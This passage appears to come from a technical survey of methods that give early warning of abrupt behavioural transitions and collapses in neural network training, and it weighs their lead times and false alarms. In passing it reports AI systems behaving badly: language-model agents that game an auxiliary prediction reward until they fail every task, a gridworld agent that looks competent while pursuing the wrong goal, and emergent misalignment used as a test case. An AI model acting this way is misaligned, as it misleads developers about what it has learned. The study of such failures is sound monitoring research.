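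Piovani and colleagues proposed a simpler alarm that avoids this problem. It adds a new type to the stability matrix once the type has grown past a small threshold, and goes off if the matrix then has an unstable direction. In their simulations, the population visibly changed soon after each alarm, and preliminary analysis suggested that its accuracy was similar to Q's. They gave no hit rate or false-alarm rate.

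Under replicator dynamics, a single rare newcomer spreads if its average payoff against the current mix exceeds the mix's average payoff. In a symmetric game without ties, where a win scores +1 and a loss scores −1, a newcomer that wins 55% of its games has an average payoff of +0.10, compared with zero for the mix. With 1,000 games, the standard error is about 0.03, small enough to detect this advantage. For the parcel agent, the equivalent comparison is between the return from going through the gap and the return from going around the fence.

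*Enhanced POET* uses a similar test in reinforcement learning. It periodically copies agents into other agents' obstacle courses and replaces the resident if a copy does better. The original POET accepted too many false positives, so Enhanced POET requires a candidate to beat the best of the resident's five most recent scores, both immediately and after one more training step. The test triggers the replacement, so it gives no lead time. Enhanced POET also measures a course's novelty by how it ranks all the agents, rather than by its surface features. For example, an agent that walks with one leg raised ranks last on flat ground but first among tall stumps.

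A newcomer that is still learning is harder to judge than a fixed type, because it may lose today and win after a few updates, and the resident policies also change. Allowing one more training step, as in *Enhanced POET*, catches only the quickest improvements. Testing every new behavior would also take a lot of compute. If each step of 1,000 training rollouts produces 20 new behaviors, and each behavior needs 1,000 games to test, the tests take 20,000 games per step. Waiting to test a behavior until it has appeared in ten rollouts would exclude many that never recur, but it would also shorten the lead time.

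## Loss correlations and loss-landscape geometry

The method that forecast jumps in the Tangled Nature model needs a stability matrix that would be far too large to compute for a neural network. In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Hennick and Corlouer (2026) use a much smaller matrix, built from the network's loss on each example in a fixed probe set, recorded during training. They reason that a new skill affects many examples at once, so the losses on those examples should begin to vary together as the optimizer starts to move toward the skill, possibly before the skill works well enough to lower them much.

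### The loss-covariance method

The method has four steps:

1. At regular intervals, compute the loss on each of the N probe examples.
2. Over a sliding window of the latest T readings, compute the covariance of every pair of losses. This gives an N × N matrix. An entry is positive if two losses tend to be high at the same time, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and near zero if they are unrelated. The diagonal holds each loss's own variance.
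3. Find the eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_N of the matrix. Each is the variance of one pattern of joint movement.
4. Track the variance of the eigenvalues, called the *spectral heat capacity*, and the *participation ratio*, (Σλ)² / Σλ², which estimates how many patterns are involved.

Suppose 100 probe examples have uncorrelated losses, each with variance 1. A shared factor then adds 0.05 to every entry of the losses' covariance matrix.

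| | No correlation | With the shared factor |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 1 | 6 |
| Each of the other 99 | 1 | 1 |
| Spectral heat capacity | 0 | 0.25 |
| Participation ratio | 100 | 82 |
| Variance of one example's loss | 1 | 1.05 |

An operator watching single examples would see the variance of each loss rise by only 5%. Tracking the average probe loss would also work here, because its variance rises from 0.01 to 0.06. The matrix is more useful when the factor raises some losses and lowers others. If the factor raises half of them whenever it lowers the other half, the eigenvalues are the same as in the table, but the variance of the average loss stays at 0.01.

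If m is the average eigenvalue, which is also the average variance of the losses, the participation ratio equals N / (1 + heat capacity / m²). Hennick and Corlouer take an earlier spike in heat capacity as a sign of a transition along a single narrow route, and an earlier rise in participation ratio as a sign of many directions loosening together. By the formula, the participation ratio can rise without a fall in heat capacity only if m rises, so logging m would reveal the same signal.

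The table assumes exact covariances. In a finite window, chance correlations spread the eigenvalues even when the losses are unrelated, so the heat capacity is about N/T instead of zero. With 100 independent readings, it would be 1.0 before the shared factor appears and about 1.4 after; with 1,000, it would be 0.10 and 0.36. Successive training steps resemble each other, so 1,000 steps contain fewer than 1,000 independent readings. A threshold therefore has to come from earlier runs with the same probe set and window.

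The heat capacity can also rise without a shared factor. A higher learning rate that doubled the variance of every loss would quadruple the heat capacity without changing the participation ratio. One erratic example with a loss variance of 6, among 99 steady ones, would produce exactly the eigenvalues in the right-hand column. Dividing each loss by its standard deviation before computing the matrix removes both problems.

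Apart from the forward passes on the probe set, the signal takes little computation, about a million multiplications per matrix for 100 examples and 100 readings. Hennick and Corlouer also describe a version for the first few steps of training, when no window of readings exists yet. It uses the losses at random points close to the current weights.

### How slower recovery makes losses move together

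Near a stable state, the variance V of the displacement y along a weakening direction grows as the recovery rate k falls. If example i's loss changes by gᵢ for each unit of y, this direction adds gᵢgⱼV to the covariance of the losses of examples i and j. With 100 examples, gᵢ equal to 0.1 or −0.1, and noise of strength 1, a fall in k from 1 to 0.1 raises V from 0.5 to 5 and the size of the added entries from 0.005 to 0.05. The largest eigenvalue rises from 1.5 to 6, and the heat capacity rises a hundredfold, from 0.0025 to 0.25. Chance correlations in a short window would hide the start of this rise.

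The gᵢ normally have mixed signs, because they sum to zero over all training examples at a minimum of the training loss. If the sum were not zero, a small step would lower the loss. Movement along y therefore hardly changes the average loss, but it does change the covariance matrix.

The method also makes it easier to use critical slowing down in networks, where the engineer doesn't know which direction is weakening. The optimizer's path follows the directions that matter for current learning, and the largest eigenvalue corresponds to the one that changes the losses most. The other premises of critical slowing down still apply, including steady noise.

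### First-order and second-order transitions

Whether there is any weakening to detect depends on the kind of transition. Physicists describe a system by its free energy, which it tends to minimize. For a network, Hennick and Corlouer use an informal version that combines the loss with the number of weight settings that achieve it. In a *second-order* transition, the current minimum flattens until it turns into something else. A simple example is

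F(x) = ax² + x⁴

While a is positive, the minimum is at x = 0 and its curvature is 2a. As a falls to zero, the curvature vanishes, recovery slows, and variance grows. Once a is negative, two new minima move smoothly away from zero.

In a *first-order* transition, two separate minima exchange places as the lower one. An example is

F(x) = (x² − 1)² − hx

At h = 0, the landscape has two equally deep valleys, at −1 and 1. When h is slightly positive, the right-hand valley is lower. Both valleys have a curvature of 8 at the changeover, so a system in the left-hand valley shows no loss of stability as the right-hand valley becomes the lower one.

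If the noise is strong, the system crosses to the other valley soon after h passes zero, and its recovery does not slow beforehand, as when the two robots change conventions by chance. If the noise is weak, the system stays in the left-hand valley until that valley disappears in a fold at h ≈ 1.54, and its recovery slows as it approaches the fold. A first-order transition can therefore give a warning if the system remains in the old state long after a better one exists.

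Hennick and Corlouer accept that first-order transitions have no early warning in the usual sense, with a partial exception for those that start from a nucleus, a small piece of the new state that then grows. Detecting the nucleus gives notice of the visible change, but only after the transition has begun. They argue that something similar happens in training when the optimizer finds a narrow valley in the loss and then moves along it. A monitor that counts a rare strategy gives notice at a similar stage.

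*From Approximation to Emergence* describes grokking as a first-order transition, in which a memorizing state dominates before the transition and a structured one after it. It also describes the visible jump as a delayed readout of a slow internal change. If the first-order picture is right, the memorizing state need not weaken beforehand, so a signal that moves before grokking would more likely be tracking the growth of the new mechanism than the decline of the old one.

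### Four transitions with known dates

Hennick and Corlouer tested the heat capacity on four kinds of transition that they could reproduce and date: learning in deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads, and emergent misalignment. They report that, without tuning, the heat capacity rose before the transition in nearly all settings.

Deep linear networks have no nonlinear steps between their layers, so their learning is easy to analyze. The smallest one multiplies its input by a weight w and then by w again, where the correct overall multiplier is s. With squared error, gradient descent changes the overall multiplier m = w² according to

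dm/dt = 2m(s − m)

This is the growth rule of the rare strategy B, with a saddle at m = 0. If s = 1 and m starts at 0.001, m takes 3.5 time units to reach one half, and most of the visible change comes at the end. Larger linear networks first turn toward a new pattern in the data and then amplify it. Hennick and Corlouer observed the losses varying together during the turn, before the amplification.

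An *induction head* is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Nghiem and colleagues monitored emergent misalignment in language models trained on narrowly harmful answers. In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Arnold and Lörch developed a method to detect rapid transitions during this training. The method combines a statistical measure of change with plain-English descriptions of behavior that a language model scores.

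The four tests don't show how much warning the signal gives or how often it is wrong. Howe (2026) notes in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* that Hennick and Corlouer report no lead times, false-alarm rate, calibration or comparison with a baseline. They also started from transitions whose location they already knew, which is the kind of evidence that leads to the prosecutor's fallacy.

The proofs concern the heat capacity, not the participation ratio, and assume that the optimizer behaves normally. They support the claim that a rise comes before a transition, but not that a transition follows every rise.

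Gradual learning probably causes false alarms, because it also makes losses move together. If every loss in the example falls steadily by 0.77 over the window, the trend alone adds 0.05 to every entry (0.77² / 12), which reproduces the table. Lowering the threshold for a notable eigenvalue would catch more gradual learning, so the line between a sharp transition and a slow one might depend on the threshold. Subtracting a straight line from each loss would remove this effect, but also part of the movement the signal is meant to detect. Testing the signal on runs where a model learns a skill slowly would show how serious the problem is.

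The probe set also has to contain the behavior. If the shared factor affects only 10 of the 100 examples, the largest eigenvalue is 1.5 instead of 6 and the heat capacity is 0.0025 instead of 0.25. Hennick and Corlouer point out that any interpretable method of detecting transitions has this weakness, because it can only detect changes in the behavior it observes. In simple tasks, a small random sample covers most of what the network can do. In a large language model, someone has to decide which behaviors to probe, so the method can miss an unforeseen strategy, just as a monitor that counts known behaviors can.

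Applying the method to agents requires a substitute for the loss. All four tests used supervised training, where each example has a fixed correct answer and therefore a meaningful loss, but an agent's training loss doesn't measure performance in the same way. An operator could instead track the log-odds of a particular action in each of 100 fixed situations. For the parcel agent, those would include situations near the fence, and their log-odds would move together as the agent's preference for the gap grew. But an operator who knew to include those situations could also get a warning by counting trips through the gap. The matrix would add something mainly when one change affects many situations that nobody thought to connect.

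### A forecast with its false alarms counted

Howe also fully evaluated a forecast of induction-head formation, using 30 small transformers trained on an artificial language with identical settings and different random seeds. Induction heads build on a simpler part, the previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. To forecast their formation, Howe set an alarm to sound when a score for the previous-token head reached 0.10.

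The alarm came before the induction ability in all 30 runs, with a median lead of 975 steps. The runs acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400, in almost the same order as their alarms (rank correlation 0.977). The best threshold on the training loss matched the order of acquisition equally well but gave a median lead of only 50 steps.

To count false alarms, Howe included 15 training runs in which the ability could not form. Ten used text without repetition, which gives a model nothing to copy, and five used a one-layer network, which is too shallow for an induction head. None set off the alarm. A fixed alarm at step 5,000 would also have preceded all 30 transitions, but it would have given a false alarm in all 15 of these runs.

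Howe then designed a language in which previous-token heads are useful for another reason. In this language, the alarm went off in all 10 blocked runs. Requiring early copying behavior at the same time as the previous-token signal eliminated these false alarms, and the combined rule had a median lead of 1,900 steps. Across all the experiments, the appropriate rule gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

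Halving the learning rate made the lead time 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Over 80 runs, the alarm tended to come about 84% of the way to the transition, so multiplying the alarm step by 1.19 gives a forecast of the transition step. For example, an alarm at step 5,000 would predict a transition near step 5,950. In a final test at a new learning rate, all five transitions fell within the range Howe had fixed in advance.

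This result depends on knowing which part of the network forms first, and few behaviors have a known precursor. The loss-covariance method doesn't require this knowledge, but Howe gives a reason for caution about such methods. In earlier experiments on grokking, one based on eigenvalues had appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a confirmation test with rules fixed beforehand, it gave false alarms in new runs that never generalized. Within single runs, it had mostly been detecting the changes Howe made to the training recipe to change when grokking occurred. Hennick and Corlouer's signal is different and may do better, but the same kind of test would show whether it does.

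### Curvature and the directions of weight updates

Other signals come from the weights and the loss surface directly. One of them, the *commutator defect*, measures whether the order of two training updates matters. Start from the current weights, update on batch A and then on batch B. Start again from the same weights and update on B and then on A. If the gradients are g_A and g_B and the curvatures are H_A and H_B, the two end points differ by about

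η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

where η is the learning rate. The defect is the length of this difference divided by the lengths of the two updates, ηg_A and ηg_B. With a single weight, gradients of 2 and 1 and curvatures of 1 and 3, the difference is 5η² and the defect is 2.5.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* sets the alarm at ten times the defect's starting level, with a minimum of 20. Besides the runs on the SCAN language task, where the network translates commands into actions, it tested the signal on Dyck, a task with nested brackets. The defect rose before grokking in all 15 of the Dyck runs that grokked. On SCAN, the lead time followed

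lead = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18

across learning rates. The formula makes the warning look generous, but it also shows how little the alarm reveals about the date. A run that groks at step 10,000 would sound its alarm near step 2,200, and one that groks at step 20,000 near step 2,300. Beyond about 39,000 steps, the formula gives a lead longer than the whole wait, so it can't hold for slow runs.

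The defect also doesn't indicate which runs will grok. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) found that the defect grows in tasks that never grok and in training without regularization, which didn't generalize either. One reason may be that the defect is divided by the size of the updates. In the one-weight example, halving both gradients doubles the defect to 5, although the curvature hasn't changed. Gradients shrink in any run that fits its training examples, whether or not it later generalizes.

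Interventions suggest that loss-landscape geometry contributes to grokking. Amplifying the effect of update order sped up grokking by about 32% on SCAN and 50% on the bracket task, but made no difference in modular arithmetic. Suppressing the part of the gradient that points away from the main path of training delayed or prevented grokking in all three tasks. Even if a geometric measure contributes to grokking, it is a poor warning signal if it is also high in runs that never grok.

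In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu (2026) takes a short window of successive weight updates, often ten, and measures how strongly they move along each of their main shared directions. Xu tracks the gap in strength between neighboring directions, such as the second and third, and reports that it changed before every grokking event. All 24 runs with weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, grokked, compared with 1 of the 24 runs without it.

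An operator who knew only whether weight decay was on could have predicted 47 of those 48 outcomes, so the comparison doesn't show that the gap adds information. On the SCAN and Dyck tasks, the gap also shrank in the runs without weight decay, though more gradually. In experiments on language models, the validation loss moved first with windows of 10, but the gap moved first with windows of 20. An alarm based on this gap would need a window fixed in advance and a control group with the same weight decay in which grokking does not occur.

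### The local learning coefficient

The *local learning coefficient* measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the network's current performance. Let ε be a small allowed increase in loss above a minimum. The volume of nearby weight settings that stay within it shrinks, as ε goes to zero, roughly as

volume ∝ ε^λ

and λ is the coefficient. For a single weight with loss w², the allowed width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. For w⁴ the width is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing. An ordinary bowl with d weights has λ = d/2, and networks usually have much smaller values because many combinations of weights do the same job. The theory behind the coefficient, singular learning theory, treats a solution with a smaller λ as simpler.

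The coefficient distinguishes the w⁴ valley from a direction that has no effect, even though ordinary curvature is zero at the bottom in both cases. It is harder to measure than curvature because the engineer has to sample many weight settings around the current one.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to reinforcement learning, where regret takes the place of loss. Regret is the best possible average return minus the agent's own. Their estimate is

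λ ≈ nβ × (average regret of nearby weights − regret at the current weights)

with nβ set to 1,000. A coefficient of 28 thus means that the sampled neighbors were worse by about 0.028 on average, in a game whose maximum return is 1. Each estimate used five sampling chains of 6,000 steps with 4,800 game layouts per step, or 144 million layouts in all. Logging probe losses takes far less computing.

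### Three policies in a gridworld

Elliott and colleagues' agent is a mouse that looks for cheese on an open 11-by-11 grid. The mixing parameter α is the fraction of episodes in which the cheese can be anywhere. In the rest, it is always in the top-left corner. The discount factor γ determines how much a longer route reduces the reward.

The agent learned with a basic policy-gradient method that had no critic. Its policy stayed nearly the same for long stretches and then changed quickly, so these runs are direct examples of behavioral transitions. With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, most runs went through three policies.

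| Phase | What the mouse does | Average coefficient, 25 runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The mouse in phase 2 can look competent because it finds the cheese whenever the cheese is in the corner or on the way there. Elliott and colleagues note that a developer who stopped training at that point would have an agent with the wrong goal.

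The coefficient rose sharply at each transition as regret fell. It identifies the current phase well around the first transition and fairly well around the second. If the estimates are roughly normally distributed, a cutoff of 200 would misclassify about 6% of phase-2 readings and 7% of phase-3 readings.

The evidence does not show that the measure rises before a transition. Its first-phase value was consistent throughout that phase, with no reported climb toward 126 before the policy changed. Elliott and colleagues used only six checkpoints per phase for these averages, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, so they could have missed a short rise just before a transition. They did not set an alarm threshold or measure lead time.

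The theory also gives little reason to expect the coefficient to change before behavior does. It gives each region of weights its own coefficient, so an agent keeps the phase-1 coefficient until it leaves the phase-1 region. The transformer study that reported stages coinciding with changes in behavior fits this account. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition.

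In every run, the coefficient also declined slowly during the last phase, while the policy and the regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to the network learning simpler ways to represent the same policy. An alarm triggered by any change in the coefficient would therefore go off during this stable period. An alarm triggered only by rises would not, but it would go off during the transition rather than before it. Elliott and colleagues suggest estimating the coefficient for single layers of the network, which might reveal internal changes that the policy doesn't yet show.

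The training settings predicted the timing better. Across the recipes that produced it, the number of steps before the change from phase 1 to phase 2 was close to

−180 + 688α + 15.1 / (1 − γ)

The formula gives about 990 steps for α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. Its error was at most 9.1%, but on the same runs Elliott and colleagues used to fit it. A higher γ delays the change because wandering then reduces the mouse's return less. With some settings the agent went straight from phase 1 to phase 3, so an operator who had seen many runs of one recipe could not assume the same sequence under another.

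### The critical data size

Singular learning theory does offer a formula for when a learner should switch. It describes an idealized Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all weight settings and revises it as it sees more attempts at the task. After n attempts, the free energy of a solution with regret G and coefficient λ is approximately

F = nG + λ log n

The learner favors the solution with the lower F. Suppose solution 1 is simple but has higher regret, and solution 2 is complex but has lower regret. While n is small, the λ log n term can make solution 1 better. As n grows, nG grows faster than log n and solution 2 wins. They are level at the *critical data size*, where

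n / log n = (gap in complexity) / (gap in regret)

With a complexity gap of 10 and a regret gap of 0.1, the right-hand side is 100 and n is about 647. The switch around that point is abrupt, because the learner's belief depends exponentially on the free energy:

| Attempts seen | Share of belief in solution 2 |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0005% |
| 600 | 2% |
| 647 | 50% |
| 700 | 99% |
| 800 | over 99.99% |

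In this first-order transition, each solution's regret and coefficient stay the same, and only the ranking of the two solutions changes. Nothing in the shape of the landscape around solution 1 weakens as n nears 647, so a signal based on that shape cannot warn of the transition.

The formula can forecast a transition only if both gaps are known beforehand. A developer can measure the regret and coefficient of the current policy, but can measure those of the next policy only in a run that has already reached it. Earlier runs of the same recipe would provide these values, but they would also show when the transition happened, which is simpler to use and requires no theory. The forecast is also sensitive to errors in the coefficients. If the true complexity gap were 20 instead of 10, the critical size would be about 1,460 instead of 647. In the gridworld, the spread of the phase-2 estimates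 was more than a third of their average.

Unlike the idealized learner, a network in training is at one point in weight space, so it can't shift its belief to a distant solution and has to move there through weight space. Elliott and colleagues call the relation between the two processes an open challenge. Their theorem also requires that no attempt can earn more than the best policy's average return from the same starting point. This condition holds when the environment is deterministic and the network can represent the best policy, but random rewards can violate it.

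Grokking shows how much the time an optimizer takes to reach a solution can matter. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats grokking as a change between competing solutions that both have almost no training loss but have different learning coefficients. Because the losses are nearly equal, the critical dataset size is very large, or doesn't exist if the simpler solution also has the lower loss, so the theory favors the simpler solution at any realistic amount of data. The theory can indicate where a long run should end up, but not how long the optimizer will take to get there. As stated in the paper, the analysis describes which solution is favored, not the dynamics of training.

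In self-play, the regret gap would change even for the idealized learner, because the opponent adapts. A strategy that is 0.1 better against the current opponent may be 0.1 worse against a later one, so a critical size computed from the current gap could be out of date before training reached it.

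## Warnings of training collapse

A training collapse is a lasting fall in performance, and warning signals are easier to test on collapses than on changes between two working strategies. Collapses are frequent. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) gave language-model agents an extra reward for predicting what would happen next, and all eleven runs that kept this reward and the algorithm's usual scaling throughout, with no countermeasure, failed. Each run took 18 to 24 hours, on eight graphics cards for the larger models, so a collapse also wastes a lot of computing time. Collapses are easy to date because the success rate drops to zero or close to it and stays there, whereas the average return rises by only 0.1 when the parcel agent changes its route.

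A collapsing agent also tends to end in a degenerate behavior that operators have seen before, so they can set an alarm for movement toward it. A new competent strategy has no fixed form to check for, and it may earn the same return as the old one.

### An agent that learned to be predictable

Wang's main experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. The agent earned 10 points for a success and nothing for a failure. Because successes were rare, Wang added a small reward at every step, equal to 0.1 times the change in the accuracy of the agent's predictions. Over an episode, these changes add up to the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy, so the extra reward can never total more than 0.1.

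The damage came from a scaling step in GRPO, which takes the rewards of a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all fail, with prediction rewards of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06. After scaling they count as −0.9, −0.5, 0 and +1.4. A coefficient ten times smaller would shrink the rewards and their standard deviation equally, so the scaled values would stay the same. If one of the four attempts succeeds, it counts as about +1.5 and each of the others as −0.5, and the prediction rewards hardly matter. (Wang's groups pooled up to 200 steps instead of four totals, which allows larger values, and the measured ones reached 5 to 9.)

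In a group where every attempt failed, the agent was rewarded at full strength for being predictable. It stayed in familiar places and failed more often, which produced more such groups. By the end, its prediction accuracy was 100%, every episode ran to the 50-step limit and no task succeeded. One collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per episode, against 4.6 for a healthy agent of the same size, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. Only 0.5% of its moves were invalid, against 17% for the healthy agent, so an operator who watched only for invalid moves would have seen an improvement.

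When Wang removed the division by the standard deviation and kept the prediction reward, the agent reached a success rate of 51.6%, close to the 49.5% of a run without the extra reward.

### A combined alarm rule

Policy entropy fell before these collapses, but it also fell in runs that were doing well. In one healthy run it dropped to 0.095 while the agent was winning. In another it dropped to 0.094 while prediction accuracy was declining, and in a third it reached 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. Wang's rule therefore raises an alarm only after three signs have occurred, not necessarily at the same time: entropy has declined, prediction accuracy has reached 95%, and episodes have reached 95% of the maximum length.

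Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs and then applied the rule once, on a fixed date, to 14 others. Three of these collapsed, and the alarm went off 73, 53 and 13 steps beforehand. It also went off in one of the 11 runs that did not collapse. A larger evaluation later put that run's success rate at 38.6%, against an average of 44.1% for the baseline, so the alarm may have detected a real weakness.

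Three hits out of three are compatible with a true hit rate as low as 29%, and one false alarm in eleven healthy runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 41%. Wang got the idea of combining signs from two of those eleven runs, so they were not an independent test. Wang never scored the runs that finished later, five of which collapsed.

The choice of healthy runs is a larger problem. In the household tasks, every run that kept this prediction reward and the usual scaling throughout collapsed, except one in which Wang left out the groups where every attempt had failed. That run is one of the eleven healthy ones, and none of the other ten combined this reward with the usual scaling. Anyone who knew this could have sorted all 14 runs correctly from their settings, so the rule adds information only about timing, which the settings predicted poorly. Wang had expected the smallest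 model to collapse first and the largest last, but success reached zero at step 30 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, step 65 for the 8-billion one and step 85 for the 4-billion one.

The lead times also count back from a late date, the first check at which success was close to zero for good. Performance had begun its decline earlier, at a point Wang calls the turn. In the 4-billion-parameter run the turn came around step 45, some 40 steps before success reached zero. After it, nothing Wang tried brought a run back:

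- Wang lowered the coefficient of the prediction reward gradually to zero, but the turn came at about step 57, with the coefficient still at 0.068, and the run collapsed.
- In another run, Wang removed the scaling 70 steps after the first zero. All 11 checks over the next 50 steps found a success rate of zero.
- Lowering the coefficient to zero faster, while performance was still rising, did prevent collapse, and that run ended at 40.1%.

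To save the run, the operator needs an alarm before the turn. The 13-step alarm came fewer than 13 steps before the turn, and probably after it. An alarm after the turn would still save computing, since the operator could stop the run, but it would not save the policy.

The share of groups in which every attempt fails is closer to the cause of collapse. In a run that collapsed, with groups of eight, this share rose from between 0.5 and 0.6 to 1.0, while in healthy runs it fell to about 0.25. It reached 1.0 only when success had reached zero, so only the rise could serve as a warning, and Wang set no threshold for the rise.

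For a run whose entropy collapses and then explodes, Verma also recommends checking several signals together: entropy, the spread of rewards and response length. Verma, who worked with one or a few graphics cards, titles a chapter "Strategy Collapse Comes First". If that order holds, an agent's behavior, such as the number of turns it takes per episode, could change before its reward falls. Turn counts are easy to log, but they also change in healthy agents.

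### How alike the rollouts are

Wang's rule requires a prediction task, but Huang, Xu and Li (2026) present an index in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that requires only the model's own answers. They used GRPO and four variants to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. On a set of competition mathematics problems, models trained with each of the five methods improved at first and eventually collapsed, in both model families shown.

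They explain collapse in terms of strategies, which they define as groups of rollouts that training strengthens or weakens together. To test whether two rollouts belong to the same strategy, they compare gradients, the directions in which the weights would have to move to make each rollout more likely. If the gradients point the same way, reinforcing one rollout also reinforces the other. They prove that, under certain conditions, training concentrates nearly all the probability for a problem on one strategy. They also prove that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to keep a given accuracy, and that this minimum rises with accuracy. Collapse occurs when training leaves the model with fewer strategies than the minimum. The minimum is known only up to an unspecified constant, so the theory doesn't give the number of strategies a particular model can lose before it collapses.

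The Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI) is their substitute for counting strategies. For each of G rollouts of a problem, they take the gradient vᵢ with respect to the network's raw output scores, which takes less memory than the gradient with respect to all the weights. Then

MEI = ‖v₁ + … + v_G‖² / (‖v₁‖² + … + ‖v_G‖²)

MEI is 1 when the gradients are unrelated and G, the number of rollouts, when they are identical. If all the gradients have the same length, MEI = 1 + (G − 1)c, where c is the average cosine similarity between pairs of gradients. The alarm threshold is 1.013, so with 16 rollouts an average cosine similarity of 0.0009 is enough to reach it.

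The threshold is three standard deviations above the mean for models that had not yet had this training. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, about one in 740 would exceed it by chance, so a model that never changed would have a 74% chance of triggering at least one false alarm in 1,000 steps. Requiring several high readings in a row would prevent most of these false alarms. But a successful run may also cross the threshold, because it only detects a departure from the model's state before this training.

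In the GRPO run that Huang and colleagues describe in detail, the index crossed the threshold early, then rose sharply, and accuracy fell afterward. They report the same order across model families and training recipes. Their main results do not include how many steps of warning the index gave or how many false alarms it raised. One benchmark, GPQA, has only four possible answers per question, and they note that concentration on one strategy need not lead to collapse there. A high index on such a task could therefore be a false alarm.

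The healthy comparison runs used the paper's own remedy, which gives the model hints about four different solution methods for each problem and penalizes any method that grows much faster than the others. The index stayed low in these runs and accuracy held up. But rollouts that start from different hints may have less similar gradients anyway, so the comparison doesn't show that the index can distinguish healthy from failing runs under the same recipe.

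Another reason for caution is that gradients of this kind average to zero over the policy that produced the rollouts, so two independent rollouts have no overlap on average, however narrow the policy is. The index still jumps when a policy is nearly deterministic. For example, suppose a policy makes a single choice between two options and picks one of them 99% of the time. In 85% of groups of 16 rollouts, all the rollouts agree and the index is 16. If one rollout differs, the index is about 0.7. The entropy of that choice, 0.06 nats, would show the same narrowing.

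### When the generator and the trainer disagree

The index would also rise if the gradients came from a slightly different model from the one that generated the rollouts. Such small differences are common because one program usually generates the rollouts and another computes the updates. The two programs round numbers differently, so a token with a probability of 0.50 in the generator may have a probability of 0.49 in the trainer.

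Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, measured this discrepancy in a 30-billion-parameter model. For every token, they divided the trainer's probability by the generator's, which gives 0.98 in the example. They then took the standard deviation of these ratios over all the tokens in a step, which would be zero if the programs agreed exactly. The discrepancy grew during training, even though the two programs receive the same weights at every step.

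One paper traces the growth in the discrepancy to errors in how much each token counts in the update. These errors act like an extra term in the training objective, and the model can drift toward parameters that make the discrepancy larger. Correcting the token weights for the discrepancy slowed both its growth and the fall in entropy, and improved validation scores. The usual limit on how much a single token can count is meant to stabilize training, but it had the opposite effect, and a stricter limit made the discrepancy grow faster. Limiting how much a whole answer can count did not cause the same growth.

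These comparisons support a link between the discrepancy and instability, but they don't show that the discrepancy changes before performance does within a run. Dong and colleagues set no alarm threshold. In the collapsed coding agent of *LEGO-RL*, a related measure of consistency crossed its threshold four steps after learning had ended. The normal size of the discrepancy also depends on the software and graphics cards, so a threshold from one system would probably not suit another.

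### Representation rank, an older signal

Before language-model agents, researchers looked for signs of collapse in the hidden layers of smaller networks. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) studied agents trained with PPO on six Atari games and four simulated walking and running tasks. PPO makes several training passes over each batch while limiting how far the policy may move. The paper's main signal, *feature rank*, is the number of independent directions needed to account for 99% of the variation in the last hidden layer. A low rank means the network represents different situations in nearly the same way.

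First, the inputs to that layer's units grew steadily in size. The rank then declined, and in some runs it collapsed at the same time as performance. Extra training passes over each batch sped up this sequence. The inputs grew in all ten environments but performance collapsed in only six, so using input growth as a warning would have given false alarms in the other four, although some of those agents might have collapsed with longer training. The rank collapse was more specific but came too late to serve as a warning.

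The collapsed agents had misleadingly high entropy. High entropy normally suggests that an agent is still exploring, but most units in the last hidden layer had stopped responding, and the network gave almost the same action probabilities whatever was on the screen. Moalla and colleagues detected this by also measuring how much the action probabilities varied between situations, and found no variation. In Wang's language-model agents, entropy fell before collapse and rose again to between 0.39 and 0.52 afterward, so an operator who looked only at the latest value could mistake a collapsed agent for one that had recovered.

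The loss of rank also explains why the limit on policy changes failed. PPO limits how much the policy changes in each situation separately, but when the network represents two situations almost identically, an update for one also changes the policy in the other. When Moalla and colleagues added a penalty on changes in the hidden layer, rank stayed higher and the collapses on two of the games disappeared. This suggests that the representation contributes to collapse, but it doesn't show that monitoring the representation would give warning. The networks were small and lacked the normalization layers standard in language models. A related signal, the share of inactive units, later did no better than chance in walker runs by Bu and colleagues.

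### Five collapses in eight seeds

The most careful negative evidence comes from Smolyanskiy and Shock, who trained world models on recorded human flights and used them to plan landings. Five of the eight runs collapsed, although all eight used identical code and differed only in the seed.

One indicator measured how much of the reward prediction depended on things that the next observations could reveal. It usually turned 90 to 155 epochs too late. In three of the five collapsing runs, it reached its lowest value at the start of training, between epochs 5 and 30, so no later turn could have served as a warning.

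One alarm rule, fixed using 19 runs, flagged any run in which the smoothed indicator fell more than 0.05 below its previous peak. The indicator had fallen by 0.061 and 0.064 in two collapsing runs and by no more than 0.044 in any healthy run, so the rule seemed to separate them. On 13 later runs, the rule caught two of nine collapses and gave one false alarm. In one of the runs it missed, the landing score fell from 152 to 9 while the indicator dropped by only 0.035.

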